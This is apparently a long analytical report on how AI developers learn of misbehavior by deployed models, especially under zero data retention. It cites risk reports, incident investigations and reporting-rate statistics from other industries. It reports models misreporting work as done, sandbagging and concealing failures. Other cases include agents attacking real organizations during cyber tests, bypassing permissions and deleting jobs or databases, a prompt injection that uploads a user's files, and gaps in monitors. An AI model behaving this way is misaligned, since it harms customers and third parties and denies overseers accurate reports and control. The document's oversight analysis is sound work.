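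Most businesses would probably contact support, and even that can be confusing. On OpenAI's forum, Toddd asked in *Just trying to help report errors* where to report images that a safety filter had wrongly blocked. The person who replied recommended using the support chat or emailing support@openai.com with the request ID, the prompt and the model's name, and agreed that the process was "more confusing than it should be". In another thread, *How to open a ticket for API bug*, one participant complained that API developers had no ticket system, and another pointed out that the support chat had apparently worked.

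Larger customers can call an account manager. Every Anthropic customer with ZDR should have a contact like this, because an account team has to enable ZDR. Account managers know the customer and can find the right colleague, which may make this the best route for a serious case. But their job is to keep the customer satisfied, so they may consider the matter closed once the insurer has a workaround.

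A deployer that buys access through an intermediary may have to report a problem through the intermediary's form first. OpenRouter, which resells access to models from many developers, lets customers report a bad output to its own team through its website (*Report Feedback*). The categories include slow responses, incoherence, factual errors, formatting and billing, but none covers a model that deceived someone or exceeded its authority. The insurer's case would probably be filed as an "incorrect response", together with ordinary factual and arithmetic errors.

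### Reports sent by software

All of these channels need a person to click, type or call. An unattended agent could use an automated one. If the insurer had a program that compared each night's changes with the original documents, it could catch the altered dates within minutes and send the developer a report with the transcript attached, before anyone deleted it.

No major model API appears to have a function for sending such reports. The closest thing at OpenAI is a setting that lets an organization share its API inputs and outputs, for one project or for all of them, which OpenAI uses to measure model quality and inform training. The setting shares ordinary traffic in bulk without flagging incidents, and a ZDR customer wants OpenAI to retain none of that data. A monitoring program could also automatically email reports to a safety address, but the developer would have to be willing to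 sort through them.

Sending a report is technically simple. Clay, which sells software for finding customers, has a command that lets a program send a bug report to Clay's team. The program supplies a message, can attach a file with an agent's transcript, and receives confirmation of whether the transcript was included. A model developer would have more to work out, such as how to handle many false alarms and how to protect confidential text in the attachments. A deployer could at least agree with its lawyers in advance on what its software may send, so that nobody has to decide this during an incident.

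### From the support desk to the researchers

The insurer's managers agree to a short report without customer names. The engineer sends the developer's support desk the name of the model, the date of the run and a list of the 140 dates before and after the change. The support agent asks for the prompt and the request IDs. The engineer finds the IDs in the usage records, but the developer has not stored the text of those requests.

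The support agent then asks the engineer to reproduce the problem, which is a normal request. OpenAI's *How can I contact support?* explains how to record a browser's network traffic while repeating the steps that led to an error. That helps with a broken web page, but the insurer's agent runs on a server without a browser. A model may also behave differently when it gets the same task again. The engineer restores the old records on a test system and reruns the agent, which corrects 1,860 records this time and lists the other 140 as unresolved. The support agent suggests clearer instructions and closes the ticket.

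The report reached the developer but got lost at the support desk. The support agent acted reasonably, because without a transcript, a badly written prompt explains the facts about as well as a deceptive model does. If the insurer had kept its logs for 90 days, the engineer could have sent the instructions, the tool calls and their results, and the AI agent's final message, along with the database's record of each change. These records might have shown that the model searched for an error, failed to find one, picked a date that would pass, and then said it had corrected the record. Researchers could have recreated the situation with made-up insurance claims and run it a thousand times to find out how often the model does this. To protect the policyholders without destroying the evidence, the engineer could have replaced each name with a consistent false one and moved all the dates in a claim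 by the same number of days.

Someone would still have had to send the file to the right team. OpenAI says that submissions through its public form help its research team, so businesses that can accept the training terms appear to have a fairly direct path to researchers. Anthropic publishes its safety address but doesn't say who reads the messages or how it handles reports about a model's behavior. A single ticket about wrong dates looks like one customer's bug. If ten insurers had the same problem with the same model, some would write to the developer and others to Amazon, Google or the company that sold them the agent, and perhaps no one would see enough of the tickets to suspect the model.

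## Do developers hear about serious misbehavior anyway?

A developer could tolerate missing a ticket about wrong dates if it could count on hearing about the worst incidents. Anthropic has published a version of this expectation. Since 2025 it has released reports on whether its models' own actions might help cause a catastrophe, including a February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model.

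Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean a model tampering with an organization's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The altered claim dates at the invented insurer would not qualify. But if a model sabotaged a customer's work, Anthropic would have to hear about it the same way it would hear about the dates, through support desks and email addresses.

### What Anthropic expects to hear

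For models deployed to outside users, Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage. It had only ordinary reporting channels, which rely on "voluntary disclosure by users or external researchers". In an appendix, Anthropic considers a model that begins to behave differently only in places the company does not directly monitor. Anthropic believes it would still hear about "a significant fraction" of highly consequential incidents indirectly, through the users affected.

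Anthropic gives no number for this fraction and does not define a highly consequential incident in that passage. The estimate would also be hard to check, because nobody knows how many incidents customers never mentioned.

Anthropic admits it put "only modest effort" into evaluating how reliable human reports of bad behavior are. It is not confident that it would hear about every important kind of problem that arose in its own internal use. Internal reports come from employees who work with the models daily, have internal chat channels for feedback, and are especially inclined to report problems when a model is new. A claims handler at an insurer has none of these advantages, so Anthropic has even less reason to be confident about reports from outside the company.

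It names the thumbs-down button, email and social media as the outside channels. These suit consumer app users better than businesses that build on the API or have zero data retention (ZDR). A bank, for example, is very unlikely to post a confidential transcript on social media.

Anthropic also counts on outside researchers. It estimates that the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers are looking for serious misalignment in its released models at any given time. They can run their own experiments, so ZDR does not stop them from discovering that a model tends to hide its failures, but they cannot find out whether it hid one in a particular insurer's deployment.

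Inside Anthropic, AI monitors check a sample of what the company's coding agents do, researchers read some of the most worrying cases, and employees review code before it enters shared systems, so the company does not depend only on people volunteering reports. In February, the AI monitoring did not cover any outside deployments.

### What the assumption supports

Anthropic's earlier models were widely used, including for high-stakes work. If one of them had consistently pursued harmful goals, Anthropic would probably have seen warning signs. It saw none, so it infers that its training process tends to produce models without such goals. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 likely had no such goals either, because it resembled its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and capabilities.

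Reports from users also help Anthropic judge its tests. A model might behave well in testing only because it has worked out that it is being tested. Anthropic saw no major difference between how its past models behaved in testing and in deployment. The less serious problems found after release had generally appeared in testing too, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to write code that passed a test without solving the underlying problem. Anthropic takes this as evidence that its tests were reasonably thorough, and as weaker evidence that its models were not deceiving it during them.

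Both inferences depend on Anthropic hearing about serious incidents. A lack of reports is reassuring if customers report most of these incidents, but if they report almost none, Anthropic would receive few reports whether or not its models behaved well.

If this assumption were wrong, the case for Opus 4.6 would be weaker but would still hold. Anthropic also tested the model in simulated scenarios, examined its internal workings and argued that it was not good enough at deception to fool these tests. It says that no single part of the argument is sufficient, and that past experience alone cannot rule out a model that evades detection very consistently.

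The assumption matters more when the harm would happen inside the customer's organization. Anthropic considered two such cases, a model undermining research at another AI developer and a model distorting decisions in a major government. It acknowledges that it can monitor these deployments far less than its own, but thinks the organizations running the model would have "a fairly good chance" of detecting steps toward catastrophe, because they could read the model's written reasoning or notice clumsy and inexplicable actions. Anthropic gives this safeguard moderate weight at other developers and little weight in governments, where it relies mainly on its finding that the model has no consistent goals that would lead it to interfere.

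Even if a government notices a problem, it still has to tell Anthropic, and it may prefer not to. Officials could treat the transcript as secret or switch to another company's model. Switching would protect the government, but Anthropic would keep selling the same model to its other customers without knowing about the problem.

### From the 2025 pilot to August 2026

Anthropic (2025) piloted this kind of assessment in a report on its summer 2025 models. It has since published several more reports, and its treatment of outside deployments has varied.

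| Report | Main models | Outside deployments | Overall risk, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 pilot | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Included | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Included, with voluntary reports as the only channel | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Left out of the risk scenarios | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
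| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Included, with harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated" | Low |

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) left out the scenarios at other developers and in governments because only a small group of customers could use Mythos Preview. It named the same three reporting channels as before and noted that this informal monitoring covered "some of the external usage". It also gave less weight to experience with earlier models, including the long period without reports of serious misbehavior by Opus 4.6, because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance over its predecessor than previous releases had been.

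Anthropic also narrowed the subject in April. In February it had included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the April assessment excludes "honest mistakes". Customers probably report honest mistakes more readily than any other kind of failure, because the model doesn't try to hide them. The remaining incidents are the ones customers are least likely to notice.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period to mid-July, again discusses the scenarios at other developers and in governments. Anthropic now claims that catastrophic harm from outside use is unlikely compared with harm from its own internal use, because outside use is lower in volume and more conservative. If such harm did begin, Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, compared with "likely" for most threats from internal use.

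The August wording is consistent with Anthropic's argument in February that much of the catastrophic risk came from its own use of its models, but it openly gives outside deployments weaker protection. Anthropic also raised its overall risk rating from very low to low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to an evaluation in which the company's models attacked real targets on the internet. The increase was unrelated to any new information about how often customers report problems.

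### What outside reviewers have checked

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior, has reviewed several of these reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the pilot's conclusion applied to both internal and external use. For Opus 4.6, METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report and other materials. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in some places.

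METR had less information for its August review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

Reviewers who work from a developer's own account can judge whether its argument is coherent, but not how many incidents its customers left unreported. METR has gone further with Anthropic's internal monitoring. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. An equivalent test of whether customers report incidents would need the cooperation of Anthropic's customers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also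 dealt with agents that developers use inside their own companies.

Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, offers less to compare. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* criticizes the Gemini 3.1 system card, which covers the model's testing and safety, for lacking any substantive analysis of loss-of-control risk. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Without such an analysis, Google DeepMind has no need to estimate how many incidents customers would report.

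OpenAI admits that its automated safety checks can miss some serious risks under ZDR, but that admission doesn't cover how many serious incidents it expects customers to report. Anthropic's assumption draws more criticism partly because Anthropic put it in writing.

### Visible damage and hidden acts

Developers are most likely to hear about misbehavior when a model does obvious damage. If an agent deletes a company's customer database, people will notice within minutes, and they will probably suspect the agent once they check its access records. The company may need the developer's help and has good reason to complain. Anthropic could expect to hear about many such cases, even from customers with zero data retention.

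If a model conceals what it did, nobody at the company knows there is anything to report. The same is true of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse work than it could. The customer sees a mediocre result and assumes the task was hard. Anthropic regards even its internal monitoring as only weak protection against sandbagging.

Anthropic's experience with its own staff fits this pattern. While Mythos Preview was in use inside the company, automated monitoring found several instances of dishonesty by the model that nobody had otherwise detected, even though Anthropic's employees are probably among the best-informed users it will ever have. The monitoring did not alert researchers to two occasions when the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Anthropic knew about these anyway, presumably because people notice when their jobs disappear. In another case, described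 in the August report, the company learned what an unmonitored agent had done only because it deleted other people's work.

These few cases do not establish a reporting rate, but they suggest that human reports and automated monitoring catch different problems, so a developer cannot assume that one can replace the other.

Even people whose job is to check an agent may stop paying attention. Anthropic employees who use Claude Code often have to approve a command before the agent runs it. In February, Anthropic said this review was weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It suggested that people had become less careful because almost every command they saw was harmless. Many employees had also set the tool to approve routine changes automatically. Programmers at a bank probably behave similarly.

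Visible damage can go unreported too, if the victim doesn't know that a model caused it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models, during tests, gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. After OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, Anthropic searched its stored transcripts, found all four cases, and notified the affected organizations. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, cites the delay in starting this search as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that it would notice serious misalignment. The comparison with customer reports is imperfect because the affected organizations were not Anthropic's customers, but the cases show that a model may harm people who don't know it is running.

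Anthropic's best reply is that misbehavior is hard to conceal. In February it argued that Opus 4.6 would make clumsy mistakes or reveal its intentions in its written reasoning before it could complete a complicated plan, which would give a customer something strange to notice. This was a reasonable argument about Opus 4.6, but it weakens as models improve. By April, Anthropic was describing Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than any earlier model and more often used without close supervision. A more capable model makes fewer clumsy mistakes, and if it works alone for a day, there may be nobody watching when it makes one.

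### Reporting rates for drugs, devices and cars

Makers of other products have depended on reports from users for much longer, and researchers have measured how many reports arrive.

Doctors and others can report suspected drug side effects to official systems, usually voluntarily. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study found side effects by a more intensive method, such as going through patients' records, and then estimated how many had reached the official system. In the median study, 94% had not, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

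Doctors also left most serious reactions unreported. In general practice, the median unreported share was somewhat lower for serious reactions, at 80%, than for all reactions, at 95%. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. Across nineteen studies of particular drugs and the serious reactions associated with them, it was 85%.

These percentages do not transfer directly to AI. They measure reports to public authorities, and a drug company may hear about a case by another route. Doctors may also see little point in reporting a side effect that is already listed in the drug's instructions, whereas a company whose agent wrecks a database wants it fixed. But a patient with a serious reaction is usually under the care of someone trained to recognize it, while neither the insurer's policyholder nor the claims handler had comparable help in recognizing the AI's misbehavior.

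Medical devices are a closer match, because the user is often an organization with lawyers and a reputation to protect. *Medical Devices*, a 1986 study by the US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that hospitals were less likely to report a problem the more serious it was. Anthropic assumes the opposite about highly consequential incidents. A hospital that fears a lawsuit may have good reason to say little about a death, just as the insurer's managers had reason to keep quiet about unreviewed edits to claims.

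This study is forty years old, and Congress has since required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries involving devices. The 1% figure also covers only reports to the FDA. Hospitals may have told manufacturers about many more problems because they wanted repairs and replacements. An AI developer is in the manufacturer's position, so it would probably hear about a larger share of problems than the FDA did.

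Carmakers offer a comparison because only some of them can detect crashes directly. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises, but they can report only the crashes they know about. Some manufacturers automatically receive data from the car after a crash, while others have to wait for a complaint, a lawsuit or a news story.

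In its first summary of these reports, in June 2022, NHTSA counted 392 crashes over about ten months. Tesla, whose cars are connected, accounted for 273 of them. NHTSA warned against using the counts to compare manufacturers, partly because some get much better information from connected cars. Tesla also had many cars on the road with such systems, so these figures don't show how much of the difference came from the data connection. But a manufacturer with few reports may have safer cars or may just know less about its crashes. Similarly, a developer that hears little from its ZDR customers can't tell from that alone whether misbehavior is rare or just isn't reaching it.

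Automatic reporting also has gaps. When NHTSA closed an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it noted that Tesla mostly received data from crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that US police record. Tesla's system was good at detecting the crashes it was designed to detect, but it missed many others. Similarly, a classifier built to find weapons research may work well and still miss an agent that lies about its results.

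### How few reports would be enough?

Reports can be useful even when most incidents go unreported. Drug regulators regularly discover new dangers from voluntary reports, even though most cases never reach them, because a few reports of the same unusual reaction can be enough to start an investigation. A developer could likewise discover a widespread fault in its model without hearing about most of the incidents.

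Suppose each incident has the same chance, *r*, of reaching the right people at the developer, independently of the others. The probability that the developer hears about none of *n* incidents is then (1 − *r*)ⁿ. If *r* is 6%, the share that reached the official system in the median drug study, the developer has a 54% chance of missing all 10 of 10 incidents but less than a 5% chance of missing all 50 of 50. If *r* is 1%, the chance of missing all 50 is about 60%, and it takes roughly 300 incidents to bring that chance below 5%.

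This supports part of Anthropic's argument. A model that consistently pursued a harmful goal across thousands of companies would produce many incidents, and if they were at all noticeable, someone would report one. Anthropic's claim about past models mostly concerns this kind of consistent behavior. Anthropic admits its case is weaker for a model that turns harmful only in rare circumstances. Such a model might cause three serious incidents in a year, and at a 6% reporting rate the developer would have an 83% chance of hearing about none of them.

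The calculation also overestimates the chance that developers hear about concealed acts, because it wrongly assumes that incidents are independent. A model that conceals its actions well probably does so in much the same way at every company, so *r* may be close to zero for all the incidents at once, and even a thousand of them might produce no reports.

The developer also has to recognize that a report describes serious misbehavior. The insurer's ticket did reach the developer, but the support agent closed it as a problem with the instructions. Anthropic states that it is more likely to set up a well-staffed investigation of a major problem than of a rare failure with no clear path to catastrophe. It had not evaluated how well its investigations of strange behavior catch misaligned models. An incident counts as heard only if someone takes the report seriously, so *r* has to include the chance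 of that happening.

Once a developer recognizes a problem, it needs to find out how widespread it is. Anthropic argues that for some kinds of internal sabotage, catching even a low percentage of attempts would probably be enough, because it could then search for most of the others. It has internal logs to search, but it usually has none for customers with ZDR, so it cannot establish by itself whether the same thing happened at many of them.

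Developers could measure their own reporting rates much as the drug studies did. A developer could ask a group of customers who keep their own logs to search them for one clearly defined behavior, such as an agent reporting a failed task as complete. Without sharing any conversations, each customer could run the search on its own systems and send back two numbers, how many cases it found and how many of them anyone had reported at the time. Customers who volunteered would probably be more careful than average, so the result would tend to overstate reporting elsewhere, and the search would miss anything the model had hidden too well for the logs to reveal. Anthropic could still replace "a significant fraction" with a figure.

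## How have failures come to light, and what did investigators need?

Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of several failures from 2025 and 2026. All of them happened in its own operations or in tests, so they are a poor guide to how often models misbehave at customers' companies, where failures are less well documented. But the accounts show what prompted each investigation and how far the investigators got with the records they had.

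### A search that began with another company's failure

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own past cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. In these tests, called capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

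Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs. By the second day, Anthropic had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into a real organization's systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organizations before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

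Nobody at Anthropic had noticed either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can easily miss six bad runs among 141,006. A check of a random tenth of the runs would have missed all six about half the time, and a check of a random hundredth would have missed them 94% of the time.

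The July search was incomplete too. The AI agent Anthropic used for it missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling files for METR, and discovered a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

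| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation |
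| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Decided that it was on a replica of the internet, later realized its mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organizations' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

The final search covered a huge number of transcripts but looked for only one kind of problem. The first scan would probably have missed a model that lied about its results without accessing the internet. Retrospective review works best when reviewers already know what to look for, which Anthropic learned in this case from OpenAI.

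### Reading the same transcripts again

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends. Claude had often written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic largely took these statements at face value.

In early September, Anthropic withdrew that judgment. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. It also regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

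Anthropic revised its view after more work on the same transcripts. Its researchers restarted each model from chosen points in the transcripts and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results without the preceding conversation. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognize that a system was real.

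Of the other two models, Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it. The internal research model, which had received some credit in July for stopping on its own, continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its earlier stop may have been luck.

A written report could not have supported any of this. An engineer who reported that "the model attacked a real company because it thought it was in a test" would have summarized Mythos 5's reasoning accurately, and the developer would probably have fixed the test but not the model. To rerun a model from the middle of a task, researchers need everything it had read and written up to that point, and these runs had lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

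Anthropic also used the incidents to test its monitors. Its new real-time monitors reliably caught such behavior. But one of its new offline monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

### Eleven months without flags

Anthropic also hires people through outside vendors to talk to its models and judge the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on these conversations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges during that time. The vendors had vetted these workers, but Anthropic thinks a malicious person could probably have gotten a job with one of them.

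A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags, so anyone who relied on the flags would have seen no alarms for eleven months.

Anthropic had kept the conversations themselves, however. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every user message for harmful biological content, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers out of a model. Staff read all of the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either good or bad purposes.

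This is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 was good at spotting dangerous conversations. The Next Web doesn't mention whether humans checked the transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag to see how many dangerous ones it had missed. Still, Anthropic could say something about almost a year of traffic that its safeguards had not covered. It also corrected its February risk report, which had left out these platforms, and warned that it now thinks other undiscovered gaps like this are more likely.

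An outside tip revealed a second problem on the same platforms. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. As thezvi notes, Anthropic then reviewed the logs to see what the contractors had done. Anthropic learned where to look from the tip and used the logs to judge how serious the case was.

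### Records that nobody read

Even when a transcript is stored, no one may look at it in time. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August risk report, recounts an experiment in which several Claude agents searched for training data that looks harmless to monitors but makes a model misbehave. One agent became uneasy about the task and decided to polish existing methods instead of looking for new ones. It wrote this decision in the agents' shared notebook, and other agents followed its example.

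The researchers were mostly watching automatic scores, which looked normal. After three days, someone thought progress was slow, opened the notebook and found the explanation. The agents had concealed nothing, so the researchers could have found it sooner by reading the notebook.

OpenAI may have had an earlier chance to catch its problem. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar cites OpenAI's acknowledgment that an internal team saw its models communicating without authorization as early as late May, but that nobody escalated this as significant. Casar also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unexpected network traffic before July 23. He wrote that Anthropic had not addressed this question in its response to an earlier letter.

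### An agent without a log

Anthropic's August report also describes a failure that left investigators with very little evidence. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company did not log this employee's use of AI or monitor it automatically. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with a setting that let them act without asking permission. Anthropic was not monitoring those agents either, and one deleted a large number of computing jobs.

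Missing jobs revealed what the agent had done. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

An accident is the most likely explanation, but an agent that deliberately deleted other people's jobs to free up capacity for its own task could have left the same damage. Better permissions would help in either case, but only deliberate deletion would give Anthropic a reason to examine how it had trained the model. In the cybersecurity incidents, researchers could test such explanations by changing the evidence and rerunning the model, but here they had no starting point for a rerun.

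Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agent from bypassing permissions. At the time of the report, its offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive clusters.

### From Anthropic's own systems to ZDR customers

The evaluation search, the contractor review and the unlogged agent are all internal cases. Anthropic controlled the accounts, could question its own staff and did not need a customer's permission to read anything. The evaluations also ran without the cyber safeguards used in its released products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks, so similar attacks may be much rarer at an ordinary company.

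The difficulty of investigating without records does apply to ZDR traffic. A developer that learns of a new failure from a competitor cannot search its ZDR customers' past traffic for the same failure. If a classifier stops working on that traffic without anyone noticing, the developer has neither flags nor text, so it could not do a review like the one of the contractors' conversations. When a customer's agent destroys something, the developer knows roughly as much as Anthropic knew about its unlogged agent, unless the customer kept a log and shares it.

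The standard 30-day retention period would not have been enough either. Anthropic found its January incident in August and its April incident in late July. By the time it discovered the contractor gap, a 30-day limit would have erased about ten of the eleven months of records. These reviews succeeded because Anthropic generally stores test transcripts and had kept the contractors' conversations for much longer than it normally keeps a business customer's.

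A customer's log may also contain less than Anthropic's. By default, Anthropic shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning, to make it harder for competitors to train models on Claude's outputs. With Fable 5, it also paraphrases much of the text the model writes between tool calls. A deployer that saves everything it receives therefore has only a shortened account, and under ZDR Anthropic normally has not kept the original. The missing material would matter most to researchers trying to tell a mistake from a deliberate act.

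The closest parallel to a customer's report came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Between July 25 and 28, it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models, with internet access and safeguards removed. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious one, the model tried to secretly add malicious code to a public software project and used a second account to fake approval for the change.

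The institute reported the incident on August 4. When Anthropic published its risk report ten days later, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts. In early September, it was still planning a full alignment assessment of them. So the developer did not immediately understand what had gone wrong, even though an expert organization had kept its records and reported quickly. A support ticket from an insurer would give the developer much less information to start with.

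Anthropic also has some evidence from real customers' traffic, though it concerns misuse. Attackers have taken over a customer's account or API key and used Claude against that customer's systems or staff. Anthropic says it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time, which it could not have done if it had discarded each request after answering it.

### Complaints about Claude Code

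In spring 2026, many customers complained to Anthropic about the same product, but the company still needed weeks to find the cause. The problem was a set of product faults, not model misbehavior, but the investigation followed much the same steps as one into misbehavior. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude does before it answers, to reduce long waits. Users said that the product felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
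- On March 26, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made this happen on every later turn instead of once, so Claude kept working while losing track of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16, it told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. This hurt the quality of its code, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

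Users were the first to report the problems. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing these reports from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its staff's own use of the product initially reproduced the problems. The idle-session bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for investigators to find. InfoQ (2026) attributes the failure of internal testing to differences between what employees and customers were using. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

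Some of the pressure came publicly from large businesses. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and that other users had canceled their subscriptions. A developer can learn from a remark like this that an important customer is unhappy, but not which sessions went wrong or what they had in common. Anthropic credits the eventual diagnosis to people who used the /feedback command or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce.

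Organizations with ZDR almost certainly cannot use that command, but they benefited because other users of the same product had the same faults and could send evidence. They cannot count on such help when a fault appears only in their own deployment, with their own tools and instructions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause of the idle-session bug, even though it affected anyone who returned to a session after a long break.

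### Deleted databases and leaked files

Failures inside other businesses mostly reach the public as short news items. Oso, which sells software for controlling access to data, collects them in a running list called *AI Agents Gone Rogue*. The list includes both accidents at companies and attacks that researchers have demonstrated. Because Oso has a commercial interest in the subject, the list is more useful for finding examples than for estimating how often failures occur.

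The best-known cases involve deleted databases. According to an older copy of Oso's list, Replit's coding assistant ignored an instruction not to change any code, fabricated test data and deleted a live database that a business was using. Replit's CEO apologized publicly, and the company introduced backups and a way to restore a database with one click.

Oso describes each case's issue, impact and resolution, so readers can learn what broke and what the company did about it. The descriptions do not establish whether the customer, the press or the company first disclosed the failure, or whether the developer of the underlying model ever had a transcript. In the Replit case, Replit, the toolmaker, apologized publicly. The customer could presumably see the conversation on screen, and Replit may have stored it. If the assistant ran on another company's model under zero data retention, that company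 would have had to ask the customer or Replit for a copy.

In another of Oso's cases, a software engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyze a question from a company forum, and the agent posted its answer there without approval. A second employee followed its advice, which set off a chain of events that ended in a data breach. The agent's transcript could explain the unauthorized post, but to explain the breach, investigators also needed to know what the second employee did and which systems that affected. A model developer outside the company would have had no record of either.

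The older copy of Oso's list also includes an attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent for general office work, in which hidden instructions make it upload a user's files to an attacker's account. Researchers found this flaw without a customer report, but Anthropic could not learn from their demonstration whether anybody had used the same attack against a ZDR customer.

### What the public record leaves out

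How failures come to light affects which ones people count. A deleted database makes news, but the developer may never hear about an altered claim date.

The public record can be badly distorted when some kinds of failure are discovered more often than others. If agents visibly destroyed data in 100 cases and concealed failed work in another 100, and the public heard about 20 of the first group and one of the second, concealment would make up about 5% of the known cases but half of the actual ones. A developer that set its priorities by the public record would put most of its effort into preventing deletions.

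Many of the well-documented cases come from Anthropic, partly because it stored the transcripts, searched them and published the results. The Next Web observed that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A company that searched less would have fewer incidents to report, even if its models were no safer.

Some cases stay secret even after the developer has investigated them. Anthropic removed one incident entirely from the public version of its August report. A Claude model that reviewed the draft with access to internal documents wrote that the incident was among the most informative about the alignment of the company's models, and that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account.

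## What share of agentic and high-stakes use lies outside any reporting channel?

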